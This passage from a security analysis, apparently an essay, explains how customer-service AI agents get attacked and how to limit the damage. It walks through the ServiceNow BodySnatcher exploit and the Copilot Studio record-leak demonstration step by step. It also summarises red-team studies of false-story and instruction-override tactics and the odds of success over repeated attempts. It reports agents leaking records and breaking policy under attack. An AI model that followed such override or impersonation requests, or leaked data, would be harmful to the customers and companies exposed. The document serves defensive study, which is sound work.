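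To become a known user, the caller only had to supply the email address of an existing account. The provider then linked the caller to that account without requiring a password or a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This route bypassed the login, so it worked even if a company required both whenever its staff logged in.

The retailer's call lookup makes a similar mistake by trusting an email address from the portal. A false address there exposes one customer's calls, whereas in ServiceNow the address determined which user the session ran as. Giving each session the end user's own permissions is usually safer than a shared account, but only if the caller can't choose the user. Costello chose an administrator, which gave much more access than a shared account limited to a few tables would have.

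Impersonation alone did not achieve much. Costello could use an undocumented setting to send the company's human support staff a message that appeared to come from the administrator, asking them, for example, to create an account for a contractor. But their replies went to a preset web address that Costello didn't control, so a longer deception would have been difficult. AppOmni judged the risk at this point "relatively minimal". That may understate the risk for a company whose ordinary topics could make important changes, but the agents clearly made the flaw far more dangerous.

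### From a context variable to an agent

ServiceNow had a separate interface for outside AI agents, and callers needed a ServiceNow account to use it. Costello read the interface's code and found that it mainly converted each request to the Virtual Agent API's format and put it in that API's queue. An attacker who knew the format could therefore send the request directly to the Virtual Agent API and avoid the account requirement.

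Some of the necessary values were in a protected script. The protection hid the script's source code, but other scripts could still read its values, and an administrator could print all of the roughly 1,000 values with one command. An attacker would need administrator access to a ServiceNow system to do this, but not necessarily the victim's.

ServiceNow has an internal topic that starts AI agents. Customers couldn't open it in the design tool, but a caller could select it by putting its identifier in a context variable. Other variables named the agent to run and gave it instructions. The topic then passed the request to planning software, which divided the job into tasks and ran the agent.

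In Agentforce, the model usually picks the topic, but Costello's request named it, so the platform did not have to select one. Hiding the topic from customers did not stop callers from starting it.

The internal topic could also run any active agent that the calling user had permission to use, even if that agent was not available in any chat. According to AppOmni, the general belief was that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with ServiceNow's AI features switched on. An administrator who had never deployed a particular agent could therefore reasonably have assumed that no outsider could use it.

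One of the example agents that ServiceNow installed with its Now Assist AI Agents application could create records in any table. ServiceNow keeps user accounts in one table and the roles assigned to them in another, so an agent that can add a record to each can create an administrator. The identifiers for this agent and the administrator role were the same on every customer's system, so an attacker could reuse one request against many companies by changing the email address.

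Costello told TechInformed that "all customers were at risk" because they all received this agent by default. That seems too broad, since the agent came with the Now Assist application and only certain versions had the flaw. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent, which suggests wide exposure but doesn't show how many ran a vulnerable version.

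### An attack without replies

The agent's replies went to the preset address, so Costello sent every message without seeing the response. The demonstration went as follows:

1. Costello sent a request in the administrator's name. It asked the agent to create a user with an email address that Costello had chosen, then give that user the administrator role.
2. The agent prepared the new account and asked for confirmation. Costello waited 8 to 10 seconds, then sent a short message telling it to proceed.
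3. The agent created the account and asked for confirmation again before assigning the role. Costello sent the same short message a second time.
4. Costello used the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page to set a password for the new account, then logged in as an administrator.

To assign a role, the agent needs the new user's identifier, which the platform generates when it creates the account. Costello received no replies and so could not supply the identifier in a second request. The first request therefore had to ask the agent both to create the user and to assign the role. The agent kept the identifier from the first task and used it for the second. A script sending separate commands to a data API would have needed to read the identifier from the first response.

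An attacker who can't see the agent's replies can change records but can't read them through the conversation. In this case, a change was enough to gain read access, because the new administrator could log in and open the records normally. An attacker who compromises a client like the delivery portal has an easier task, because the client receives the agent's replies.

Willing points out that the attack needed no clever prompt injection. Costello asked in plain language for something the agent was designed to do, and the platform had identified the caller as someone allowed to request it.

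### Why confirmation didn't help

ServiceNow had set the agent's tool for creating records to "supervised", so the agent had to get approval before using it. The approval request went to the preset address, where Costello couldn't read it. But the platform accepted the next message in the conversation as the answer, and Costello could send that message.

Confirmation inside a conversation lets an honest user see and refuse a proposed action if the agent has made a mistake or followed instructions planted in a record. It doesn't help when the caller is the attacker, because the attacker can approve their own request.

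ServiceNow could have made its confirmation harder to fake by including a random code in each request for approval and requiring the caller to repeat it. This would have stopped Costello, who couldn't see the replies, but a compromised portal receives them and could repeat the code.

A company needs to get approval through a channel that the client doesn't control. For example, ServiceNow could show the request on a page that the real administrator must log in to, or send it to a phone number already on file. The request should describe the exact change, and the approval should apply only to that change. Otherwise an attacker might get approval for a harmless record and use it to assign a role. For a change as serious as adding an administrator, the company could require a second person's approval, although routine work would then have to wait for that person.

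Based on its earlier research, in which ServiceNow agents recruited other agents, AppOmni recommended human supervision for powerful agents, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. That advice suits attacks through planted text, where an honest employee is asked to approve the agent's action. In BodySnatcher, the agent was already supervised, but this didn't help because the attacker calling the agent was also its supervisor.

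### Disclosure and repair

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. ServiceNow fixed the flaw and emailed customers about it on 30 October. The company published the CVE record on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix, and AppOmni's technical details also became public that month.

According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave the update to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. Those customers who hadn't installed it by January faced a greater risk once the details were public.

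In its immediate response, ServiceNow replaced the providers' credentials and removed the agent that Costello had used. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because customers may have made the same configuration choices in their own code or in other companies' products.

In the CVE record, ServiceNow classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges. That describes the record-creating agent well but understates the failure to check who was calling. An agent whose privileges suit a real administrator is still dangerous if a stranger can pose as that administrator.

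ServiceNow knew of no exploitation when it disclosed the flaw. CISA, the US cyber security agency, also marked exploitation as "none" on 14 January, according to MITRE, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. No public report of exploitation seems to have appeared since. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, as Costello told TechInformed. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar internet address or a new account with an external email address.

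BodySnatcher is separate from ServiceNow's June 2026 incident. In that incident, TechInformed reported, outsiders queried an interface that gave access to data without a login, and no agent was involved.

### Which countermeasures break the chain

Costello's attack depended on several weaknesses in sequence, so a company could have stopped it at several points. The countermeasures differ in how much they would still let an attacker do.

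| Countermeasure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A different secret for each customer | Using one secret against every customer | Stealing one customer's secret and attacking that customer |
| A second factor when linking accounts | Becoming a user by giving an email address | Misusing the sessions of real users through a compromised client |
| Removing the record-creating agent | Creating an administrator through that agent | Using another agent with similar powers |
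| Disabling dormant agents | Running agents that nobody uses | Running agents in regular use |
| A fixed list of topics for each client | Selecting the internal topic | Misusing the topics on the list |
| A record-creating tool limited to a few tables | Creating accounts and assigning roles | Adding false records to the permitted tables |

**Unique secrets** would have prevented one leak from exposing every customer, but suppliers lose customers' credentials too, as Klue did. AppOmni likewise notes that even a complex secret gives no protection once stolen. Replacing the old secret shuts out people who knew it, but if all customers shared the new one as well, another leak would expose them all again.

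Requiring a second factor to link accounts was the best single defence against Costello's attack, because it would have worked even if the attacker had the secret, and regardless of which agents the company had. ServiceNow already let customers require a second factor for any provider, but changing the setting isn't enough. The script that links accounts must also issue the challenge and check the answer. A company that changed only the setting might wrongly believe it was protected.

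A second factor protects less against a compromised client. Once a user passes the check, even on ServiceNow's own login page, the client could still send its own messages in that session.

ServiceNow stopped the demonstrated attack by removing the example agent, but customers can build agents that are just as powerful. An attacker would probably have to find the identifier of each company's custom agent, which would make it much harder to attack many companies at once. Removing the example agent also doesn't prevent the impersonation, so the attacker could still message support staff in an administrator's name.

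AppOmni recommends that companies review agents before putting them into production. This review helps with custom agents but could easily have missed this one, because ServiceNow supplied it and nobody needed to deploy it. Companies should therefore review every active agent, including those that came with the software.

**Disabling dormant agents.** Suppose a company has 40 active agents and has deployed 12 of them to chat channels. An attacker using BodySnatcher could have run any of the 40 that the impersonated user was allowed to use, not only the 12 that administrators might expect outsiders to reach. If 20 of the undeployed agents are dormant, disabling them halves the number available to an attacker. The benefit could be much smaller if the most powerful agents remain active.

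ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for managing AI systems, flags active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. A company that waits for this warning leaves an unused agent available for about three months. Keeping new agents inactive until someone needs them would be better.

Virtual Agent's ordinary topics were already narrow, and reducing their number would not have stopped Costello, who selected an internal topic. To enforce a limit, the platform has to check every topic a client requests against a list the client can't change. A portal for filing tickets could then start only the ticket topic, whatever identifier it sent.

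Restricting what the agent's tool can do limits the damage if that check fails. If the tool could create only support tickets, an attacker posing as an administrator could fill the ticket table with false requests but couldn't use the tool to create an account or assign a role.

**Single sign-on** is another possible defence. If everyone had to log in through the company's central login system, an attacker couldn't use the new account. AppOmni argues that this would fail because the attacker could first tell the agent to enable direct login, or to create an interface that reads and changes records without any login. AppOmni doesn't describe testing either method, but both are plausible for an agent that can write to any table, because the platform may also store its login settings and interface definitions as records.

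## Whether the model itself refuses

A more cautious model might have refused to create an administrator account for Costello. But real administrators also ask for new accounts, and nothing in the conversation distinguished Costello from them.

A compromised delivery portal is even harder to recognise, because it can send the same messages it sends for honest shoppers. The model has no way to detect who is typing or whether someone has altered the portal's code, and it will refuse requests that look identical to it at the same rate. If the portal sends 5,000 honest questions a day and an attacker adds 200 with the same wording, a model that refused half of the attacker's questions would also refuse 2,500 honest ones.

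Asking about forty different customers in one conversation might expose the attacker, since few shoppers do that. But if the attacker starts a new session for each customer, as in the call-records example, the model receives only one ordinary question per session.

The model's judgement is more useful when the attacker has to ask for something that honest callers rarely want or that the company's instructions forbid. Tests of support agents usually include such a clue. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), for example, one caller claims a manager's authority to change an email address, while an honest customer completes verification before asking for a refund. An attacker who takes over a session after a real customer has verified leaves no such clue.

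### Asking outright

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested what agents do when a user simply asks for confidential data. The researchers filled two Salesforce test systems with synthetic records: 29,101 for a company that sells to other businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The agents had two general search tools, much like the retailer's "query records" action. Of the 4,280 requests, 3,800 were ordinary work and 480 asked for information the agent should withhold, such as another customer's phone number, internal performance figures or unpublished pricing rules. A separate model read each reply and judged whether the agent refused or showed awareness that the information was confidential.

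With standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of the 240 confidential requests in the business-to-business system, and several refused none. When the researchers added guidelines telling the agents to decline requests for sensitive information, refusals of single requests rose to 62.9% for GPT-4o mini but only to 1.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gave details bit by bit, GPT-4o mini refused 47.9%.

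The guidelines often made the agents less useful. On two customer-facing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. GPT-4o mini refused the most, but its completion rate stayed at 8.5%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The standard instructions contained no confidentiality guidelines, so the near-zero refusal rates didn't show agents breaking rules. An agent that didn't refuse may not have leaked anything either, since it might have searched and found nothing. Even the best agent completed only about 58% of ordinary single-request tasks. The experiment does show that a company can't assume an agent will work out which records are confidential without being told.

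### Callers with a false story

A caller who knows an agent's rules can use more effective tactics than asking outright. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker that targets customer service agents. One model identified the parts of the company's policy that blocked the request, a second invented a story to get around them, a third listed true facts to avoid mentioning, and a fourth held the conversation. For example, to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify, the attacker could claim to have bought insurance and not mention the cheap fare.

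The researchers ran each scenario four times. In the 20 airline scenarios, an agent using GPT-4o took the forbidden action in 70% of conversations, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 17 scenarios. A simulated user who just asked for the forbidden action succeeded 42.5% of the time.

The 30 retail scenarios are closer to the delivery portal's case. The agent had to authenticate the user before any sensitive action, and it had a tool for doing so. The GPT-4o agent broke this rule in 2.5% of conversations, and at least once in two of the 30 scenarios. An agent using Qwen2.5 70B broke it in 31.7% of conversations, and at least once in 14 scenarios. The retail rule may have been broken less often because it required one definite step, whereas the airline's rules depended on circumstances a customer could invent, but the study didn't test this explanation.

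The researchers also tried to strengthen the agents' instructions. Telling the model that policy outranks the user's requests helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked better, but over four tries the attacker still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios on average. The attacker had the full policy, which someone who stole a portal's credentials might not have.

False stories also work on more recent models. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), attackers posed as people the user trusted and tried to manipulate the agent over several messages. All 11 models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6, were vulnerable to some of the attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% on the Chinese-language tasks, and the agents verified less than 32% of the time. Adding defensive instructions sharply increased the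 agents' unsupported claims about what they had done. The agents in this test worked for an honest user whom a third party was trying to cheat, but with a compromised client, the agent may have no honest party to ask.

*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) suggests that checking a false story through a channel the attacker controls can make an agent trust it more. Attack success rose from 16.3% to 19.9% as attackers got more personal information and agents got fewer independent ways to verify it. The rise is small, and two of the seven models didn't show it. The same problem could arise if the retailer's agent asked the delivery portal to confirm that a shopper had logged in.

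### Overriding the agent's rules

Other attackers try to make the model disregard its instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times. In one case, a user persuaded a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records, much as an attacker would want the retailer's agent to do with its data.

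Attacks through direct chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in material the agent read. For breaches of confidentiality, the figures were 7.8% and 29.8%. The lower figures are the better guide to the risk from a compromised client, because it communicates with the agent through direct chat, although it could also plant text in records. Common attack methods included fake system instructions, text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun with different rules.

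The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. The models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after one attempt, and for nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had already worked at least once, so a typical attack would succeed less often. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

Models released in 2026 resist such attacks much better. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker rewarded for finding messages that make a model violate its instructions. A technique that imitates the model's reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its planted instructions succeeded against Sol.

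OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports further progress. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, and its failure rate on planted instructions was 0.21%, roughly an eighteenth of Sol's. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in both training and testing, so these scores may overstate how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker. Gray Swan supplied a more independent test, using 1,810 planted attacks that people wrote for its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

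A "direct attack" in OpenAI's tests is an attempt to override instructions from the developer or the system. The 99.99% figure therefore applies only when the agent has an instruction that forbids the request. It doesn't mean Astra would refuse 99.99% of a thief's lookups, because most of them might break no instruction. The large gains are in recognising attempts to override instructions. There is much less evidence of improvement against plausible lies, and better training can't help the agent detect a malicious request that is identical to an honest one.

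OpenAI also tested how often Astra causes harm by mistake in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Data left the company improperly in 4.3% of the relevant tests with Astra, compared with 14.1% with Sol. Requiring the agent to ask for the user's approval before certain actions cut Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged at 4.5%. This requirement wouldn't stop a hostile caller, who would give the approval, as Costello did.

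### The Copilot Studio demonstration

In August 2025, researchers from Zenity, the firm that later demonstrated SalesBleed, presented an attack in which a customer service agent emailed them complete CRM records. They had copied an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had promoted on YouTube. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the attack went as follows:

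1. The researchers emailed the agent, which was set to respond to anyone who wrote to its inbox. They got it to reveal the names of its files and tools.
2. They sent a second email that used one of those names, and the agent replied with the entire contents of a file listing which employees handled which customers.
3. A third email told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool to fetch customer records. The agent sent back dozens of them, as many as fitted in one message, and no employee had to click on anything.

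*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Zenity had connected its copy of McKinsey's agent to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate system for testing. The records therefore didn't belong to real customers, and the demonstration shows that an agent of this design could leak a customer database, but not that McKinsey's agent ever did. The attacker was a stranger with an email account, whereas a compromised client would start with more access because it already has a valid session.

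Zenity reported the vulnerability on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical and paid an $8,000 reward. It issued a fix on 24 April, before the presentation. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix relied mainly on classifiers, which screen incoming messages for signs of an attack. The original emails no longer worked, but Zenity argued that attackers could always find another wording, language or harmless-looking subject to get past the classifiers.

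Zenity sells protection for AI agents and benefits from this conclusion, but a later test supports it. In December 2025 Tenable, another security firm, used a short prompt to make a Copilot Studio travel agent change a price from $1,000 to $0. The test shows that screening hadn't made agents on the platform safe from hostile messages. It doesn't show that Microsoft's fix for Zenity's emails had failed, because Tenable attacked a different agent with a different aim.

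### Three hundred attempts

Training and screening stop many attacks. An old trick copied from the internet will probably fail against a current model, and several defences together can stop determined attackers too. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% got past the simple safeguards in the first challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had multi-step defences.

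The opposing argument is that an attacker with a valid session can keep trying after a refusal. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 95%. At ten seconds per reply, 300 attempts take 50 minutes.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If *p* were 0.01%, Astra's failure rate on direct attacks, the attacker would need about 30,000 attempts. At about ten seconds per attempt, that would take three and a half days in one session, or 50 minutes across a hundred simultaneous sessions, unless the company limits how many requests a client can send. A hundredfold improvement in the model is valuable, but an attacker who can send enough messages may still get through.

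But real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may never work, no matter how often the attacker repeats them, while others work easily. Suppose half of an agent's rules fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a rule at random and attacks it 300 times now has only about a 50% chance of success. For a given average, this variation always lowers the attacker's chance of success, because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ rises more slowly as *p* increases.

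In published tests, a single strong prompt injection attack got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported a rate of 17.8% for Opus 4.6 when it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model and number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
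|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

Extra safeguards reduced the last measured figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts, so a model's environment can matter as much as the model itself. These tests show how repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but because they used planted instructions, they don't measure how often a hostile client would succeed.

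An attacker can learn from each refusal what to change. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful planted attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine agent in OpenAI's office after observing how a simulated version responded. The agent sold an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

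An attacker can do much of this practice where the company can't see it. Zenity worked on a copy of McKinsey's agent, and in the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on others too. The retailer might see only a few attempts instead of 300. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it with the next customer's name, so the second record may take far fewer attempts than the first.

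## Least privilege, and what each limit removes

A model that usually refuses may eventually comply, so a company also has to limit what a successful request can do. The standard way is least privilege, an idea that Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Multics was an early multi-user system whose designers put unusual effort into security.

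Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that giving programs and users only the privileges they need limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. Two of the other principles support this one. Access should require explicit permission, so a record nobody thought about stays inaccessible, and the system should check every access to every object.

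### Four places to set a limit

The retailer can apply least privilege to the token's scopes, the running user's permissions, the mode an action's code runs in, and the action's parameters.

Scopes control which interfaces a token can use, but they don't filter records. For example, removing "api" from the portal's token closes the data API, but everything the agent can fetch is still reachable through the agent. Salesforce warns administrators that broad scopes can let high-risk actions "succeed quietly", because nothing breaks when they run.

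The running user's permissions are more fine-grained. On Salesforce they apply to objects (kinds of record, such as customers or parcels), to fields within an object, and to individual records. The retailer could let the agent's user read parcel records but not customer records, see a parcel's status but not the recipient's phone number, and see only parcels still on their way. Kovala advises against giving several agents the same permission set, because a permission an administrator adds for one agent then applies to all of them.

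Vendor-supplied accounts need the same review. Tenable (2025) found that some tools in Dialogflow, Google's service for building conversational agents, ran under a Google-provided identity with broad permissions across Google's cloud. A user who could edit a tool could use that identity to call services they had no permission to call themselves. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team compromised a single agent on Vertex AI, another Google service, and used the agent's default permissions to read data elsewhere in the customer's project.

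Limits on parameters control what a caller can ask an action for. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* sets rules for packages that partners distribute. Their actions may not accept record identifiers, object names or field names that the user controls. If an action for a customer-facing agent returns private data, a verified customer identifier must restrict everything it touches. In Salesforce's example, an order lookup works as follows:

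1. The action receives the customer identifier from the verification step and the order number from the user.
2. It finds the customer's contact record, and returns an error if the identifier is empty or matches nobody.
3. It collects only the orders that belong to that contact.
4. It returns the order in this collection that has the requested number.

Someone who types another customer's order number gets nothing, regardless of the model's judgement, because step 3 has already excluded that order.

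Salesforce also gives conflicting advice. Its *Best Practices for Building Agentforce Apex Actions* (2025) recommends generic actions that work on many kinds of record, such as one that starts an approval process for any record. A generic action saves developers from writing several specific ones, but it also gives a hostile caller more kinds of record to target. The retailer could keep the generic code and place a narrow action in front of it that sets the kind of record, so that neither the client nor the model can choose it.

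### Calculating reach

These limits combine into a formula for the reach of a session. For each action *a*, let *D*(*a*) be the records that the action can address with values the client is able to supply. Let *P*(*a*) be the records allowed by the permissions the action runs under. Then

*Reach* = ⋃ (*D*(*a*) ∩ *P*(*a*)), over every action *a* in every topic open to the session.

If every action runs with the permissions of the agent's user, this reduces to the *A* ∩ *T* used earlier for sessions under that user. The general form is needed because different actions can run with different rights.

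Excess reach is what the agent adds to the client's own access. If *R* is the set of records that the client's token could read without the agent, then

*Excess reach* = *Reach* ∖ *R*.

An attacker's total access is *Reach* ∪ *R*. A company should calculate this as well as excess reach, because the excess can grow even when the attacker has gained nothing. For example, if the retailer removes the "api" scope, *R* becomes empty and the excess grows to equal the whole reach.

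Suppose the delivery company is carrying its 50,000 parcels to 40,000 of the retailer's customers, and its token can read the status of those parcels directly. The running user is either broad, with access to all 2,000,000 customer records and every parcel, or narrow, with access only to the records of the 40,000 customers with an open delivery and their parcels with this company. The portal's topic contains either "query records", which accepts any query, or "parcel status", which needs a parcel number and the matching postcode. All the code respects the running user's permissions.

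| Running user | Action in the topic | Reach | Excess reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Query records | 2,000,000 customer records and every parcel | All of it except the 50,000 known statuses |
| Narrow | Query records | 40,000 customer records and 50,000 parcels | 40,000 customer records |
| Broad | Parcel status | 50,000 known statuses, and others if the attacker guesses the postcode | Only the guessed ones |
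| Narrow | Parcel status | 50,000 known statuses | None |

Narrowing the user alone removes 98% of the customer records from reach, and narrowing the action alone removes all of them. The narrow user is still worth having as a backstop, because if an administrator later adds "query records" to the portal's topic, the retailer exposes 40,000 customers instead of 2,000,000.

Field permissions can improve the second case further. If the narrow user can read only parcel numbers, postcodes and statuses, "query records" can't return any of the 40,000 customers' phone numbers, and the result is nearly as good as in the last row.

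### Code that ignores the running user

The two rows with a narrow user depend on the action's code respecting that user. Many Agentforce actions are flows, and Salesforce's *Security Considerations for Flow Design* describes three modes for them:

- User mode applies the running user's permissions for objects, fields and records.
- System mode with sharing applies the rules about individual records but ignores permissions for objects and fields.
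- System mode without sharing returns all records.

In system mode, the last mode, *P*(*a*) is the whole database, regardless of the running user. If "query records" runs this way, the retailer's narrow user exposes all 2,000,000 customers again, along with anything else the query can address. An administrator who reviewed only the user's permissions would still conclude that the agent could see 40,000 customers. "Parcel status" exposes much less because it still requires a number and a postcode. System mode only lets the attacker guess other companies' parcels again.

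The same problem arises in Apex code. According to Salesforce's *Use the with sharing, without sharing, and inherited sharing Keywords*, code that a developer marks "without sharing" can reach records that the current user can't. For years, Apex also ignored the user's object and field permissions unless the developer chose to enforce them. Version 67.0 of the platform's API, part of the Summer '26 release, enforces them by default. Salesforce's *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights* calls the accompanying changes the most significant to Apex security in years.

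The new default applies only to code that uses the new version. According to Salesforce's *Apex Security and Sharing Model*, system mode remains the default in version 66.0 and earlier, so an action written in 2025 may ignore the running user's permissions until a developer updates it. The change also does little for a company whose agent runs under an integration account with broad permissions, because enforcing those permissions blocks almost nothing.

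For flows, even the default is hard to establish. The security guide lists system mode without sharing for any flow that doesn't start from a screen. Salesforce's *Your Guide to Determining the Flow Running User and Its Execution Context* says that autolaunched flows, which agents can use as actions, run in the mode of whatever calls them, except that they run without sharing when Apex calls them. Salesforce's training exercise *Debug Flows as Another User* gives the default as system mode with sharing. Some of these pages may be out of date. The retailer can avoid relying on the default by setting the mode explicitly in each flow, then testing the action under an account that should see almost nothing.

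System rights have legitimate uses. A flow that creates a sales lead may need to search all existing leads for duplicates, including ones the user can't see. Salesforce recommends putting that search in a separate subflow with system rights and creating the lead in user mode. If the subflow returns only whether a duplicate exists, a hostile caller gets one yes-or-no answer per query and can't read the lead itself.

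### Reading and writing

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary treats read and write permission as separate, and the reach formula must likewise be calculated for each. The portal's agent only has to report where parcels are, so it doesn't need write permission. If it has none, an attacker can't use it to redirect a parcel or change an account, but can still steal whatever the agent reads.

Suppose the retailer then decides to let shoppers change delivery instructions through the portal. A general "update record" action that runs as a user with broad permissions would be a poor choice. An attacker could replace the email address on a customer's account, request a password reset and log in, using write access to gain read access. Costello's attack on ServiceNow did the same when the agent created an administrator account.

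A narrower action could accept a parcel number, a postcode and one of three choices: the door, a neighbour or a collection point. An attacker could still send 50,000 parcels to the wrong place, which would be expensive, but couldn't take over an account. If the action accepted a free-text note instead of fixed choices, the attacker could plant instructions in it for another agent to read.

| Limit | Reading that remains possible | Writing that remains possible |
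|---|---|---|
| Token without "api" | Anything the agent's actions can fetch | Anything the agent's actions can change |
| Running user restricted to open deliveries | Details of 40,000 customers | False changes to those customers' records |
| Code in user mode | Anything the running user may read | Anything the running user may edit |
| Parcel number and postcode required | 50,000 known statuses | Misdirecting 50,000 parcels, if the action can change deliveries |
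| No write permission | Everything the other limits allow | None, unless code runs with system rights |

A permitted change to a record can have effects beyond that record. Many companies have flows that start automatically when a record changes, and these run with system rights. If changing a delivery option also updates the customer's account, any list of what a session can write should include the account. Salesforce advises developers to keep such flows from modifying unrelated records, or to check the user's authority first.

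Salesforce also requires partners' actions to get confirmation before altering data, but a compromised client can confirm its own request, as Costello did.

### Checking every call outside the model

Fixed permissions have to cover every task an agent might perform, so they are always wider than any one task needs. Researchers have built systems that set a narrower policy for each task and use ordinary software to check every tool call against it.

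In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) express a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its parameters. The software applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
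2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes a wider policy that allows the agent to read email and post there.
3. A solver, a program that decides logical statements, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). This one is wider, so it needs approval.
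4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

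CaMeL, another design from 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan, and the other reads untrusted material such as emails but can't change the plan. The software labels each value with its origin and who may access it, then checks those labels before a tool runs. It can therefore refuse to send a message to an address taken from a stranger's email.

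CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Tallam and Miller estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a job involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Tests in *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, describes the loss of completed tasks as modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

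Later systems enforce the policy in different ways. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses the kernel, the core of an operating system, to connect the agent only to the functions its task needs. On banking and Slack tasks, planted instructions led GPT-4o mini to try 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked all of them. This is strong evidence that the barrier works, but the barrier can't stop an attack that uses a function the task needs.

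*NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. With the Gemma model, attack success fell from 46.5% to 0% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 70.5% to 0% on its Slack tasks. But the benchmark's score didn't capture all the harm. Some planted instructions still diverted payments to the user's existing payees. In a travel task, an agent using a Llama model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because the written policy didn't forbid it.

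In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the researchers inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker had full control of the model. Eighteen of 609 attacks (about 3%) succeeded despite the checks, four of them because the policy had omitted a combination of tools. As with NOMOS, the software enforced the rules it had, and most of the remaining risk came from cases the rules didn't cover.

#### Whose requests these systems trust

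Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that the attacker controls only the data the agent reads. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also trusts the user's first message. AgentDojo's attacks also come from planted text, so the results for seL4 and NOMOS don't measure protection against a hostile caller.

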